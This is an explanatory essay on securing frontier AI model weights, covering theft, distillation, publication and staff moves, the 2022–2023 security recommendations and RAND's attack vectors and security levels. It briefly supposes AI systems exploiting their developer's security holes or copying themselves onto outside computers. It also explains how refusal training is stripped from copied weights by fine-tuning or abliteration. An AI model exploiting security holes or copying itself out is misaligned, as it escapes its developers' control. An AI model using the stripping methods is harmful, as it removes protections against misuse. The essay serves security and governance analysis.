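# Protecting AI model weights: the 2022–2023 recommendations and the spread of capabilities by distillation, publication and staff moves

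## Four ways a capability can leave the company that built it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers, which hold nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run and alter the model. Protecting model weights means keeping that file from anyone the developer has not authorized to have it.

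In 2022 and 2023, people planning for very capable AI urged frontier developers (companies training models at or near the best capability of the day) to make sure nobody could steal their weights. RAND, an American research organization, later set out what this would take in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. But a rival can acquire much of a model's capability without stealing its weights. It can train its own model on the other model's output, read published research, or hire the people who did the unpublished research.

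### Weights and the two stages of training

A neural network passes its input through layers of small processing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the sum is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the bias b is another learned number (RAND, like most people, counts biases as weights). The unit then applies a simple transformation to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. During training, an algorithm responds to each error by shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

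Training has two main stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast collection of text, and often images and sound. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of technical knowledge. This stage takes weeks or months on very large clusters of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has a lot of knowledge but, when a user asks a question, tends to continue the text instead of answering.

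Post-training makes the base model useful. The developer may train it on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the correct solution to a mathematical problem. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training and more human work. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

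Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Both stages change the same weights, so one file contains both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, and anyone who can change the file can change either.

### What a customer sees, and what a download gives

Most customers use AI models through a chat application or an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving outputs, and never hold the weights. The model runs on machines that the developer controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer supplies examples, and the developer runs the extra training.

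An API customer sees the model's answer but not the weights, the training data or the filters that check prompts and answers. Often, part of what the model writes is hidden too. Before the final answer, current models produce a reasoning trace, in which the model breaks the problem into steps and tries approaches that it may abandon. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers pay for this text and can see how long it was, but they cannot read it, though they can ask for a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model writes the summary and the customer receives the full trace only in encrypted form. The customer's software sends the encrypted trace back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it.

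A reasoning trace shows how to get to an answer, which makes it good training material for somebody else's model. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says the purpose of encrypting traces is to prevent such training.

Open-weight models are at the other end of the range of access, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People often call these models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most of their developers keep back the training code and the data. A downloader therefore gets the model without a full account of how to make it. Even so, a university with a modest budget can study the model, a small company can adapt it to a language that the large developers neglect, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. The developer cannot reverse the release, because removing the model from a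 hosting site stops casual users but leaves the copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers choose to release open weights. The rest of this section covers capabilities that leave without any decision by the developer, or at least without a decision to hand over that particular model. Open release is still relevant because, as RAND observes, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public.

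### The four routes

Capabilities can leave a company through theft of the weights, distillation from the model's outputs, published methods, and staff who move to another employer. These routes differ in what the receiver gets and how much work it still has to do.

| Route | What passes to the receiver | What the receiver must still supply | What the receiver ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The finished file | Chips to run the model, knowledge of its architecture, some engineering skill | An exact copy |
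| Distillation from outputs | Answers to the receiver's prompts, sometimes with reasoning traces | A model to train, chips to train it on, well-chosen prompts, skill in training | An approximation, closest on the tasks that the prompts covered |
| Published methods | A recipe | Chips, data, engineers who can make the recipe work | A new model that approximates the capability |
| People who move | Unpublished know-how and experience | Chips, data, the rest of a team | A new model that approximates the capability |

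Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. RAND argues that rebuilding a frontier model's weights takes the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into them, whereas someone who has the file needs only the computing power for inference and the model's architecture. Inference, or running the finished model, costs very little per word. The architecture is the plan of how the layers fit together, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Getting the model to run could still take serious engineering if the architecture contains many unpublished novelties and the thief has none of the developer's code, but a thief who got the weights may well have taken the code too.

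A thief who steals a model's weights learns little about how to build the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he labels as hastily written, that the weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer built the model. He allows for an exception if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, because the thief could then extract some of their contents by prompting the stolen copy.

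Distillation means training one model, the student, on data produced by another, the teacher. Training usually adjusts the student's weights until its text resembles the teacher's. Developers routinely distill their own models to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large one's ability. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher belongs to someone else whose terms of use forbid it. The receiver does not get the teacher's weights. It sees only answers to the questions it asks, so TDWI (2026), an education and research firm for data professionals, describes the resulting student as an approximation of the original on those tasks. The receiver also needs a student that is already fairly good, such as an open-weight model, because a model that has not been pre-trained would gain little from another model's answers.

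Published methods transfer even less of the finished product. A paper may explain a better way to do reinforcement learning or an architecture that needs less memory, but a reader who wants the benefit must still train a model. Of the things RAND lists as necessary to rebuild weights, the paper supplies some of the algorithms, and the reader must provide the computing power and data.

People who change employers can bring what the papers leave out. Unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better is usually called algorithmic secrets. It can include a trick that takes one sentence to explain, or the knowledge that a plausible but expensive idea does not work. Many employees need such knowledge to do their jobs. RAND notes that researchers must know a model's architecture to improve it, that engineers must know it to make the model run efficiently, and that it is compact enough to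 leave "in the mind of an engineer". The new employer still has to pay for a training run.

An employee who leaves with the weights on a drive has stolen them, so the case belongs in the first row of the table even if the motive was a job at a competitor. The last row is for employees who take only their experience. A company can also combine routes. For example, it might distill a closed model into an open-weight one, following a published method and hiring someone who has done it before.

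### Why a copy can lose its safeguards

Developers of closed models rarely rely on refusals alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of that field, describes a combination of training, content classifiers (programs that flag dangerous prompts or answers) and enforcement of the developer's usage rules. The classifiers and the enforcement are outside the weights. A thief who runs the model on other machines has no reason to run the classifiers, and the developer has no account to suspend and no prompts to inspect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes removing content filters from an open-weight model as trivial, and the same is true for any copy on hardware that the developer does not control.

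The trained refusals are in the weights, so a thief copies them too, but the thief can then continue the training. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests shifts the weights away from refusal and can leave most of the model's knowledge intact. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of such experiments and concludes that safety behavior from fine-tuning is shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights. In some of the experiments, even training on harmless data weakened it. A more targeted technique, which its users call abliteration, removes the part of the model's internal processing that leads to refusals. The model then stops refusing requests of any kind, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

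Researchers have shown this on open-weight models, because they can obtain those weights. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team from the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, could modify every leading open-weight model it tested to bypass the protections. The same seems to apply to stolen weights, since they are the same kind of file. A stolen model may even be easier to misuse. A developer that intends to publish weights can prepare for tampering, for instance by filtering dangerous biological texts out of the pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that this filtering holds up far better against later fine-tuning than protections added in post-training. A developer that expects to keep its weights private and monitor every conversation has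 less reason to filter out such texts.

Outsiders can also retrain a closed model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* mentions an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning API. But the developer can close that service or correct the model for all its customers at once, and it has neither option for a copy that someone else holds.

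A model trained by distillation may have no safeguards to remove, because the receiver chooses which of the teacher's answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Anthropic claims that students trained this way can inherit capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging the practice, but the claim is modest and follows from how the method works. A company that builds a new model from published methods, or with newly hired staff, also has to add its own safeguards if it wants any.

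### What closing one route could achieve

RAND concentrated on weights because of how much a thief saves by stealing them and because protecting them is feasible. The file is very large, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent, and most people who use the model don't need to read the weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying. Architecture is harder to protect, and training data often come from public sources. Since RAND's advice to secure the weights was based partly on what developers have the best chance of protecting, it doesn't imply that most capability leaves through stolen weights.

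Even if a developer makes its model weights impossible to steal, rivals can still query the model, read the developer's papers and hire its staff. What does protecting the weights achieve if those three routes stay open?

Protecting weights is still useful, at least in theory, because only theft delivers the exact model, at once, to a receiver who may have neither the chips nor the people to train one. Theft can also reach a model that is not yet on sale, whereas distillation needs outputs, which outsiders cannot get from a model that only the developer's staff use. Banerjee sees real value in stealing such a model if it would speed up the thief's own AI research, but he adds that frontier weights are worth much less to a thief if open-weight models are only slightly behind. The value of protecting weights therefore depends on how long the other routes take, who has the resources to follow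 them, and how close the resulting models come to the one that could have been stolen.

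## What the 2022–2023 recommendations asked for, and the argument behind them

The first people to press AI companies to protect model weights were thinking of models far more capable than any that existed. In May 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Ladish and Heim (2022) warned in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that skilled hackers, including those working for states, would probably break into organizations developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They feared that a careless group would steal, by hacking, AGI that it could not have built. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim worked with GovAI, an AI governance research group, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

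### The demands in date order

Ladish and Heim began with ordinary security measures: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encrypted communications, strong multi-factor authentication, staff training and background checks. They also said that organizations developing AGI should reach security similar to that of national governments, which is much harder.

They supported it with recent break-ins elsewhere. Pegasus, a hacking tool that a private firm sold to governments for millions of dollars, could take full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. At the other extreme, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2020 by manipulating a few employees, and a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia. Ladish and Heim thought that teenagers had probably carried out the Twitter attack and perhaps the Nvidia one too. None of these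 attackers was after an AI model, so the cases are weak evidence of how hard weights are to steal. But they make it hard to believe that a young AI company with ordinary defenses could keep out a state. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that protection against states was a core problem of the 2022 post.

Besides weights, Ladish and Heim's post worried about source code, the suppliers of chips and software, and governance researchers who might know something of strategic value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety work, emphasized weights more clearly. In August 2022 he began a series with *AI strategy nearcasting*. Nearcasting means working out what people should do if transformative AI, powerful enough to remake science and the economy, arrived soon in a world otherwise much like today's.

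The next post, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, introduced an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* considered what Magma should do about everyone else. Karnofsky wanted Magma to prioritize internal security because its own AI systems might exploit security holes and outsiders might copy critical information, "especially its AI systems' weights". In December 2022 he explained the problem to a wider audience in *Racing through a minefield*.

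In February 2023, Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help* asked real companies for stronger security than commercial incentives would call for. He thought that building systems secure enough for very high-stakes AI could easily take years, so he recommended that companies hire some people for everyday security and others to experiment with unusual setups that might become necessary later.

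Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, addressed his proposals to the US government instead. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023), he suggested requiring developers to have a license to build frontier models. He also suggested that the law require especially strict computer, building and personnel security for these models, both during and after training.

In May 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to provoke bad behavior from their models. The list also included protection against espionage, and security that would increase with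 a model's capabilities until it could withstand attacks by states.

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky then imagined a voluntary standard for models that seemed able to do everything needed to copy themselves and survive on outside computers. A company that followed the standard could not deploy such a model, or train significantly larger ones, without strong assurances that the model was secure and behaved as intended. Reputable outsiders would check the security by penetration testing, which means trying to break in with the owner's permission. This demand is more useful than "strong security" because it is clear whether a company has the test results before it proceeds.

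Weeks later, in July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to employees whose jobs required it, and to run a program for detecting insider threats. The same month Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, which called for two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to the most sensitive systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for temporary access.

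Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined a class of more dangerous models, ASL-3. For these models, it required enough security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them without significant expense. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, listed securing weights among nine areas of good practice. Three days after its publication, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

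RAND also published an interim report on securing weights in 2023, before its 2024 report set out five security levels. By December 2023 the argument was familiar enough that *Safeguarding the Safeguards* made it in one line, giving strong security around weights as an example of how to limit the number of groups that can deploy AI in high-risk ways on their own.

The many similar recommendations made in this short period don't independently confirm one another, because several of their authors belonged to one small circle. Muehlhauser commented on Ladish and Heim's draft, and RAND thanked both Heim and Karnofsky for help with its 2024 report. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, with equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but the argument the texts share has to be judged on its merits rather than by how many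 of them make it.

### Why a few months seemed worth so much

Karnofsky spread the argument over several posts. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The first careful developer to build very powerful AI will need a lead of some months over everyone else, to make that AI safe and to help others do the same.
2. Less careful groups would use the same AI without doing this work, and some of them will try to steal it.
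3. Whoever steals the weights has the AI almost at once, so a successful theft ends the lead.
4. Imperfect security can still delay a theft by months.
5. Therefore developers should give the protection of weights high priority and begin before the dangerous models exist.

Karnofsky valued a lead of even a few months because he expected the AI to do much of the safety work. A company whose AI could do a human researcher's job could run a huge number of automated researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. These researchers could also look for evidence of danger that would persuade other companies to slow down. Karnofsky assumed that the imaginary company Magma would have more than six months but less than two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something comparable.

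This part of the argument depends on the developer's character as well as its speed, since a company can also use a lead to make money or build something still more powerful. Karnofsky admitted in the *Playbook* that it was hard to tell reliably whether a given company's leaders would act well. A lead also helps much less if the first very powerful systems can't be trusted to do safety research. He thought early systems could well be safe enough for this, but he did not claim to know.

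Ladish and Heim listed three reasons states might steal an AI model: military uses, ordinary economic espionage, and the possibility that governments would come to see AGI as strategically decisive. They qualified the third reason because it depends on what governments believe, and a government that did not take AGI seriously might leave the companies pursuing it alone.

Karnofsky thought it pretty likely that a thief would not get the full benefit from the weights alone, because the thief might also have to recreate the software around the model, the procedures for using it and the environment in which its developers worked. He offered this as one more reason not to despair about security. But it also weakens the case for concentrating on weights. If a thief still has months of work to do, the theft shortens the developer's lead without ending it, and the surrounding software deserves protection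 too.

Karnofsky argued that imperfect security could delay theft by months, in response to people who thought the situation hopeless. He believed it was probably feasible to make stealing a finished, powerful model "at least difficult and unreliable" for a state. If a typical attempt took months, the developer could use that time, and a government might deter some attempts by threatening to retaliate. He did not estimate how much delay any particular measure would add. The figure of months was his own judgment, and nobody had yet tested it on a frontier model.

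Some readers of Ladish and Heim's post were less hopeful. One, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, wrote that truly secure infrastructure would require a company to design and make its own hardware and run software it had mathematically proved correct. No single person would control any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the largest number of spies the company might have on its staff. The reader noted that even the American intelligence agencies had not kept out every mole.

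That reader also raised a problem that comes from inside the lead-time argument. Security costs money and slows people down, so a careful developer that adopts it may lose ground to a careless one. If new controls delay theft by six months and cost the developer two months of progress, they are probably worth having. If they delay theft by two months and cost six, the developer has used up its own lead trying to protect it. (The numbers are invented, but the comparison is one that a company would have to make.)

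The argument also needs a premise that its authors left mostly unstated, which is that rivals have no other way to catch up in the same few months. Suppose that a rival could get the capability in *T* months by theft and in *R* months by its fastest other route, whether that is distillation, published methods or hiring. The lead is then

lead = min(*T*, *R*),

the smaller of the two numbers. Better security raises *T*, and the lead grows with it until *T* reaches *R*. After that, further security adds nothing to the lead over that rival. If *R* is twelve months, raising *T* from one month to nine adds eight months. If *R* is four months, the same effort adds only three.

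The formula leaves out some things that favor protecting weights. The other routes give only approximations, so *R* depends on how good a copy the rival needs. *R* also differs from one rival to another, and may be very long for a group that cannot train a large model. Still, the case for making weights the first priority is much stronger if *R* is long for the rivals that matter most.

One reader in 2022 agreed that keeping states out was extremely hard but doubted that it mattered much, arguing that very little of the research that advances AI passes between researchers by espionage. The reader gave no evidence, and the comment concerned research rather than finished models, which are what a thief of weights would get. But it raised the right question of how much of the spread of AI capabilities would stop if espionage stopped.

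### Outputs, papers and people

Ladish and Heim did not mention distillation or model extraction, which is a broader term for reconstructing a model or its abilities from its answers. Their post mentions an API once, as part of the system a company has to secure, noting that OpenAI had built one to give outsiders limited access to GPT-3. They did not consider what a customer might do with the model's answers. Neither Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today* nor the security section of his *Playbook* mentions distillation or extraction.

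Muehlhauser did mention distillation, though not by that name, in his well-known list of twelve policy ideas from April 2023. The first idea was to control the export of frontier models, and he added in one sentence that the government should also restrict API access in some ways. His reason was that someone could use the access to generate a dataset good enough to train a smaller model to similar performance. He did not explain which restrictions he meant, or how to impose them without making the service worse for honest customers.

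Publication got more attention. Karnofsky's imaginary company was to share some information with cautious developers and withhold it from incautious ones. He told real companies that putting out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers was better by default, and he suggested that each company set up a process for deciding whether to publish its latest breakthrough. He wanted less hype and slower progress across the field, so he would have had reason to discourage such papers even if nobody ever stole a model.

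*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, gave the most detailed treatment. It examined how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous knowledge, and made three proposals. The first was a review board inside each company to advise leaders before major papers or model releases, with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. Wasil and colleagues expected the burden to be small, because at the publication rates of the time the board would give full review to only three to ten major decisions. Researchers would also fill out a questionnaire about how a release might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by intensifying competition.

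Their third proposal was meant to let researchers get credit for a risky finding without publishing it right away. They would write it up, timestamp it and store it in a private, encrypted repository, then publish when another team published something similar or, if they chose, after a set period. The authors compared this with Robert Hooke, who announced his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first. The scheme can slow the spread of an idea that only one team has, but it does much less when several teams are about to find the same idea, because the idea becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it.

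Wasil and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that the release of GPT-3 had sped up the spread of similar models, partly by revealing how it worked. They also thought that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. Companies had already begun to disclose less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and methods from its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

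The staff recommendations mainly addressed spies, leaks and carelessness. Ladish and Heim called people the weak point of information systems and wanted training and background checks. Karnofsky advised companies to be selective about employees and investors, partly to reduce the risk that they would leak sensitive information. Wasil and colleagues described one AI company that told employees only what they needed to know for their work. Such a rule also limits how much an employee can take to a competitor, but Ladish, Heim and Karnofsky did not discuss researchers who resign and join another company, and whose only possible breach of the rules is in what they remember.

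The people making recommendations in 2022 and 2023 therefore knew that capabilities could leave in other ways, but they treated those ways very unequally. By the end of 2023, there were rules about which employees could access the weights and what kind of attacker the defenses had to stop. There were also detailed proposals on publication that companies were free to ignore, but only Muehlhauser's sentence addressed outputs.

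### The objection that restriction concentrates power

Some critics saw the emphasis on keeping models in few hands as a danger in itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), responding mainly to proposals for licensing frontier models. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, he argued, restricting full access to a few companies and governments gives them enormous power over everyone else. The public would have only the limited products they chose to offer. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and keep its development open, so that society at large could study the technology and defend itself.

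Howard was criticizing more than protection against theft. A company can prevent the theft of an unreleased model and still publish the weights later, so his argument isn't a reason to leave weights unsecured. But it does count against the lead-time argument, because a lead is meant to give one developer something very powerful that others don't have, and better security makes that situation last longer.

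Wasil and colleagues had already addressed this worry when they defended restricted sharing. They granted that spreading power among many groups is usually good, but thought it could backfire with a technology whose careless use endangers everyone. If ten developers have the same model and nine are careful, the tenth may still release it. Having more competitors close behind the leader also puts more pressure on everyone to cut corners. Karnofsky answered similarly. He worried that AI could become more powerful than nuclear weapons, and he did not think that giving everyone access as soon as possible would be the right approach at that point.

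Wasil and colleagues also said that their reply depends on the leading developers being relatively responsible. Howard was unwilling to assume that, and Karnofsky had admitted how hard it is to check. They disagree largely about whether it would be worse to trust a few companies that turn out not to deserve it, or to give a dangerous capability to many groups when one careless group is enough to cause harm. Security practice cannot settle that question, because keeping everyone else out makes the danger worse if the people who hold the weights can't be trusted.

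### Demands that someone could check

Some of the recommendations are too vague to test. A company can always say that its security exceeds what commercial incentives call for, and "similar to that of national governments" leaves open which government, or which part of it, is meant. Others specify a control, a document or a type of attacker, so an auditor with enough access could find out whether the company complied. The table lists the clearest demands. The evidence in the last column is mostly inferred from the demand, since few authors specified how to check it.

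| Demand | Source | Evidence that a developer had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Current software, end-to-end encryption, strong multi-factor authentication, staff training and background checks | Ladish and Heim | An audit of devices, accounts and hiring records |
| Security on a level with national governments | Ladish and Heim | Defenses that hold against a test team with the skills and resources of a state |
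| No deployment or significant scale-up of a dangerous model without strong assurance of security | Karnofsky's *Playbook* | Results of an outside penetration test, dated before the deployment or training run |
| Review of major papers and model releases by safety, governance and security staff | Wasil and colleagues | A standing board and written recommendations |
| Access to unreleased weights only for staff who need it, with a program to detect insider threats | White House commitments | Access lists and logs, and a working detection program |
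| Two-party control of the most sensitive systems | Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* | No employee can reach those systems without a colleague's approval |
| For ASL-3 models, theft unlikely by non-state attackers and significantly expensive for states | Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Tests that imitate each type of attacker |
| Reports to the government on who holds the weights and how the company protects them | Executive Order 14110 | The filed reports |
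| Limits on API access, to stop customers from training similar models on the outputs | Muehlhauser's *12 tentative ideas* | Access limits designed for this purpose, and tests of whether they work |

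## How weights could be stolen, and what would stop it

Most of the demands from 2022 and 2023 named an attacker, such as a state, but didn't work out what that attacker could do or which defenses would stop it. RAND tried to answer both questions in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them from frontier developers.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from weakest to strongest. The first is amateurs. The second is professionals who make a moderate effort or go after the easiest targets. The third combines criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and the company's disgruntled employees, because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. The fourth covers standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.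 The fifth covers the few operations those countries prioritize.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to one file

The report lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, taking over employees' credentials, defeating the system that checks credentials, and going around the main defenses. The last may take little skill if there is an unguarded copy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs once lost control of data on 17.5 million people when someone stole a laptop on which an employee kept a copy. An AI company could make the same mistake by leaving a backup or files from a training run unguarded.

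Conventional hacking accounts for only 15 of the 38 vectors. The largest single category is physical access, with seven vectors that range from gaining access to an employee's device to a military takeover. Attackers can also compromise the company's suppliers, listen in on its equipment and conversations, bribe or extort its staff, or plant job candidates. The last category, which is specific to AI, covers flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to copy a model from its answers.

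RAND included a vector if it found evidence that it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors, though mostly on targets other than AI companies. The categories differ so much that defending well against one does little to protect against the others. A company with excellent software security, for example, can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

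### What the feasibility estimates measure

RAND estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued about them in workshops. RAND then used a rough average, excluding any claim that known cases directly contradicted. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

A score describes the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic, widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also doesn't account for how often an attacker might try. If each operation had a 20 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So the scores don't measure how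 likely a particular developer is to lose its weights.

RAND's scores are least reliable for states, the attackers that worried people most in 2022. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. They mostly thought that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. RAND warned that its scores might be too low, partly because states probably have methods that outside experts have never heard of. It also criticized judging feasibility by what an attack costs to develop, because a state that has already built a tool for another operation can reuse it for much less.

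### From SL1 to SL5

RAND used the scores to build five security levels, one for each class of attacker. It placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Each level includes all the defenses from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, logs of access to the weights, basic encryption, prompt software updates |
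| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, a watch on every copy, outside security reviews, a funded plan for responding to incidents |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
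| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 departs more sharply from ordinary practice, because defenders stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Eight of the 38 attack vectors seemed feasible only for states, so a company could meet SL3 without considering them.

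The layers matter because defenders at the higher levels have to assume that some of their defenses will fail. If each layer hypothetically failed one time in three, two would fail together one time in nine, four one time in 81, and eight one time in 6,561. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all eight, they give the company no more protection against that administrator than a single layer would.

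RAND presents these lists as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given that disagreement, a company's claim to meet SL4 is better evidence of what it has installed than of whom it can keep out. Companies set their own targets in similar terms. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers insiders and corporate spies, but it covers state programs only if they use broad, non-targeted techniques. This puts it near SL3.

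### Access, approval and confidential computing

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Copy-resistant interfaces partly resolve this disagreement, because they let researchers run or fine-tune a model through a restricted program without permission to copy the file.

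If a sensitive action needs several people's approval, one bribed or blackmailed employee can't carry it out alone. A company can enforce the rule cryptographically by splitting a key so that nobody holds all of it. Employees can still conspire, so companies may rotate who approves what.

Encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary computer, someone with full control of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the computer's own operating system cannot access. Before the processor receives the key, it also proves cryptographically which software it is running.

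RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing as a next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still reports gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

Someone with physical access to a machine can often get around its encryption later, so RAND's physical measures become stricter with each level. At SL3, guards or locks protect the data center at all times, and staff search it for unauthorized devices. SL4 bans devices near the weights, and at SL5 nobody enters without supervision. The higher levels also require protection against information leaking through a computer's power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts think these signals carry too little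 data to leak a whole model, but they could leak an encryption key.

### A narrow way out

An egress limit makes use of the size of the weights. It caps how much data can leave the computers that hold them, ideally in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise the cap. The time needed to remove a model is

days = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ bytes allowed out per day.

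A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If outbound data were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy the model out using the entire allowance, or 2,000 days using only a tenth of it to hide among legitimate traffic.

A thief could speed this up by storing each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantization. This could shrink the same model to half a byte per weight, usually with some loss of quality, and cut the time needed to 50 days. If the company kept copies at five sites, each with its own cap, a thief inside all five could take a different fifth from each and finish in ten days. Small models are harder to protect with a cap even without these methods, since one with 65 billion weights at two bytes each could be stolen in 13 days.

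The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on what the model is for. English text takes up roughly six bytes a word, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 1.7 billion words. That is plenty for a company's own researchers, but it could be too little for a popular chatbot, especially one that also makes images or video.

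A cap that delays removal by 200 days protects the weights for only 200 days unless somebody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the cap low enough to make removal infeasible on any timescale that matters, even if nobody detects the attempt. They don't specify a number because it depends on the model's size and the attacker. They assume the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and call for other controls where this isn't true.

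### Copying a model through its answers

Egress limits do almost nothing to stop distillation, because it uses answers that the company sends out on purpose. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, less than one day's allowance in the example.

RAND's scope includes "mimicry" of the weights, and two of its 38 attack vectors involve the model's outputs. One is model extraction, which RAND defines narrowly as working out the actual weights. Experts' opinions of it ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, though researchers had already recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary API access. The other is model distillation. RAND points out that this avoids the difficulty of recovering so many individual weights, since the student model only has to behave like the teacher.

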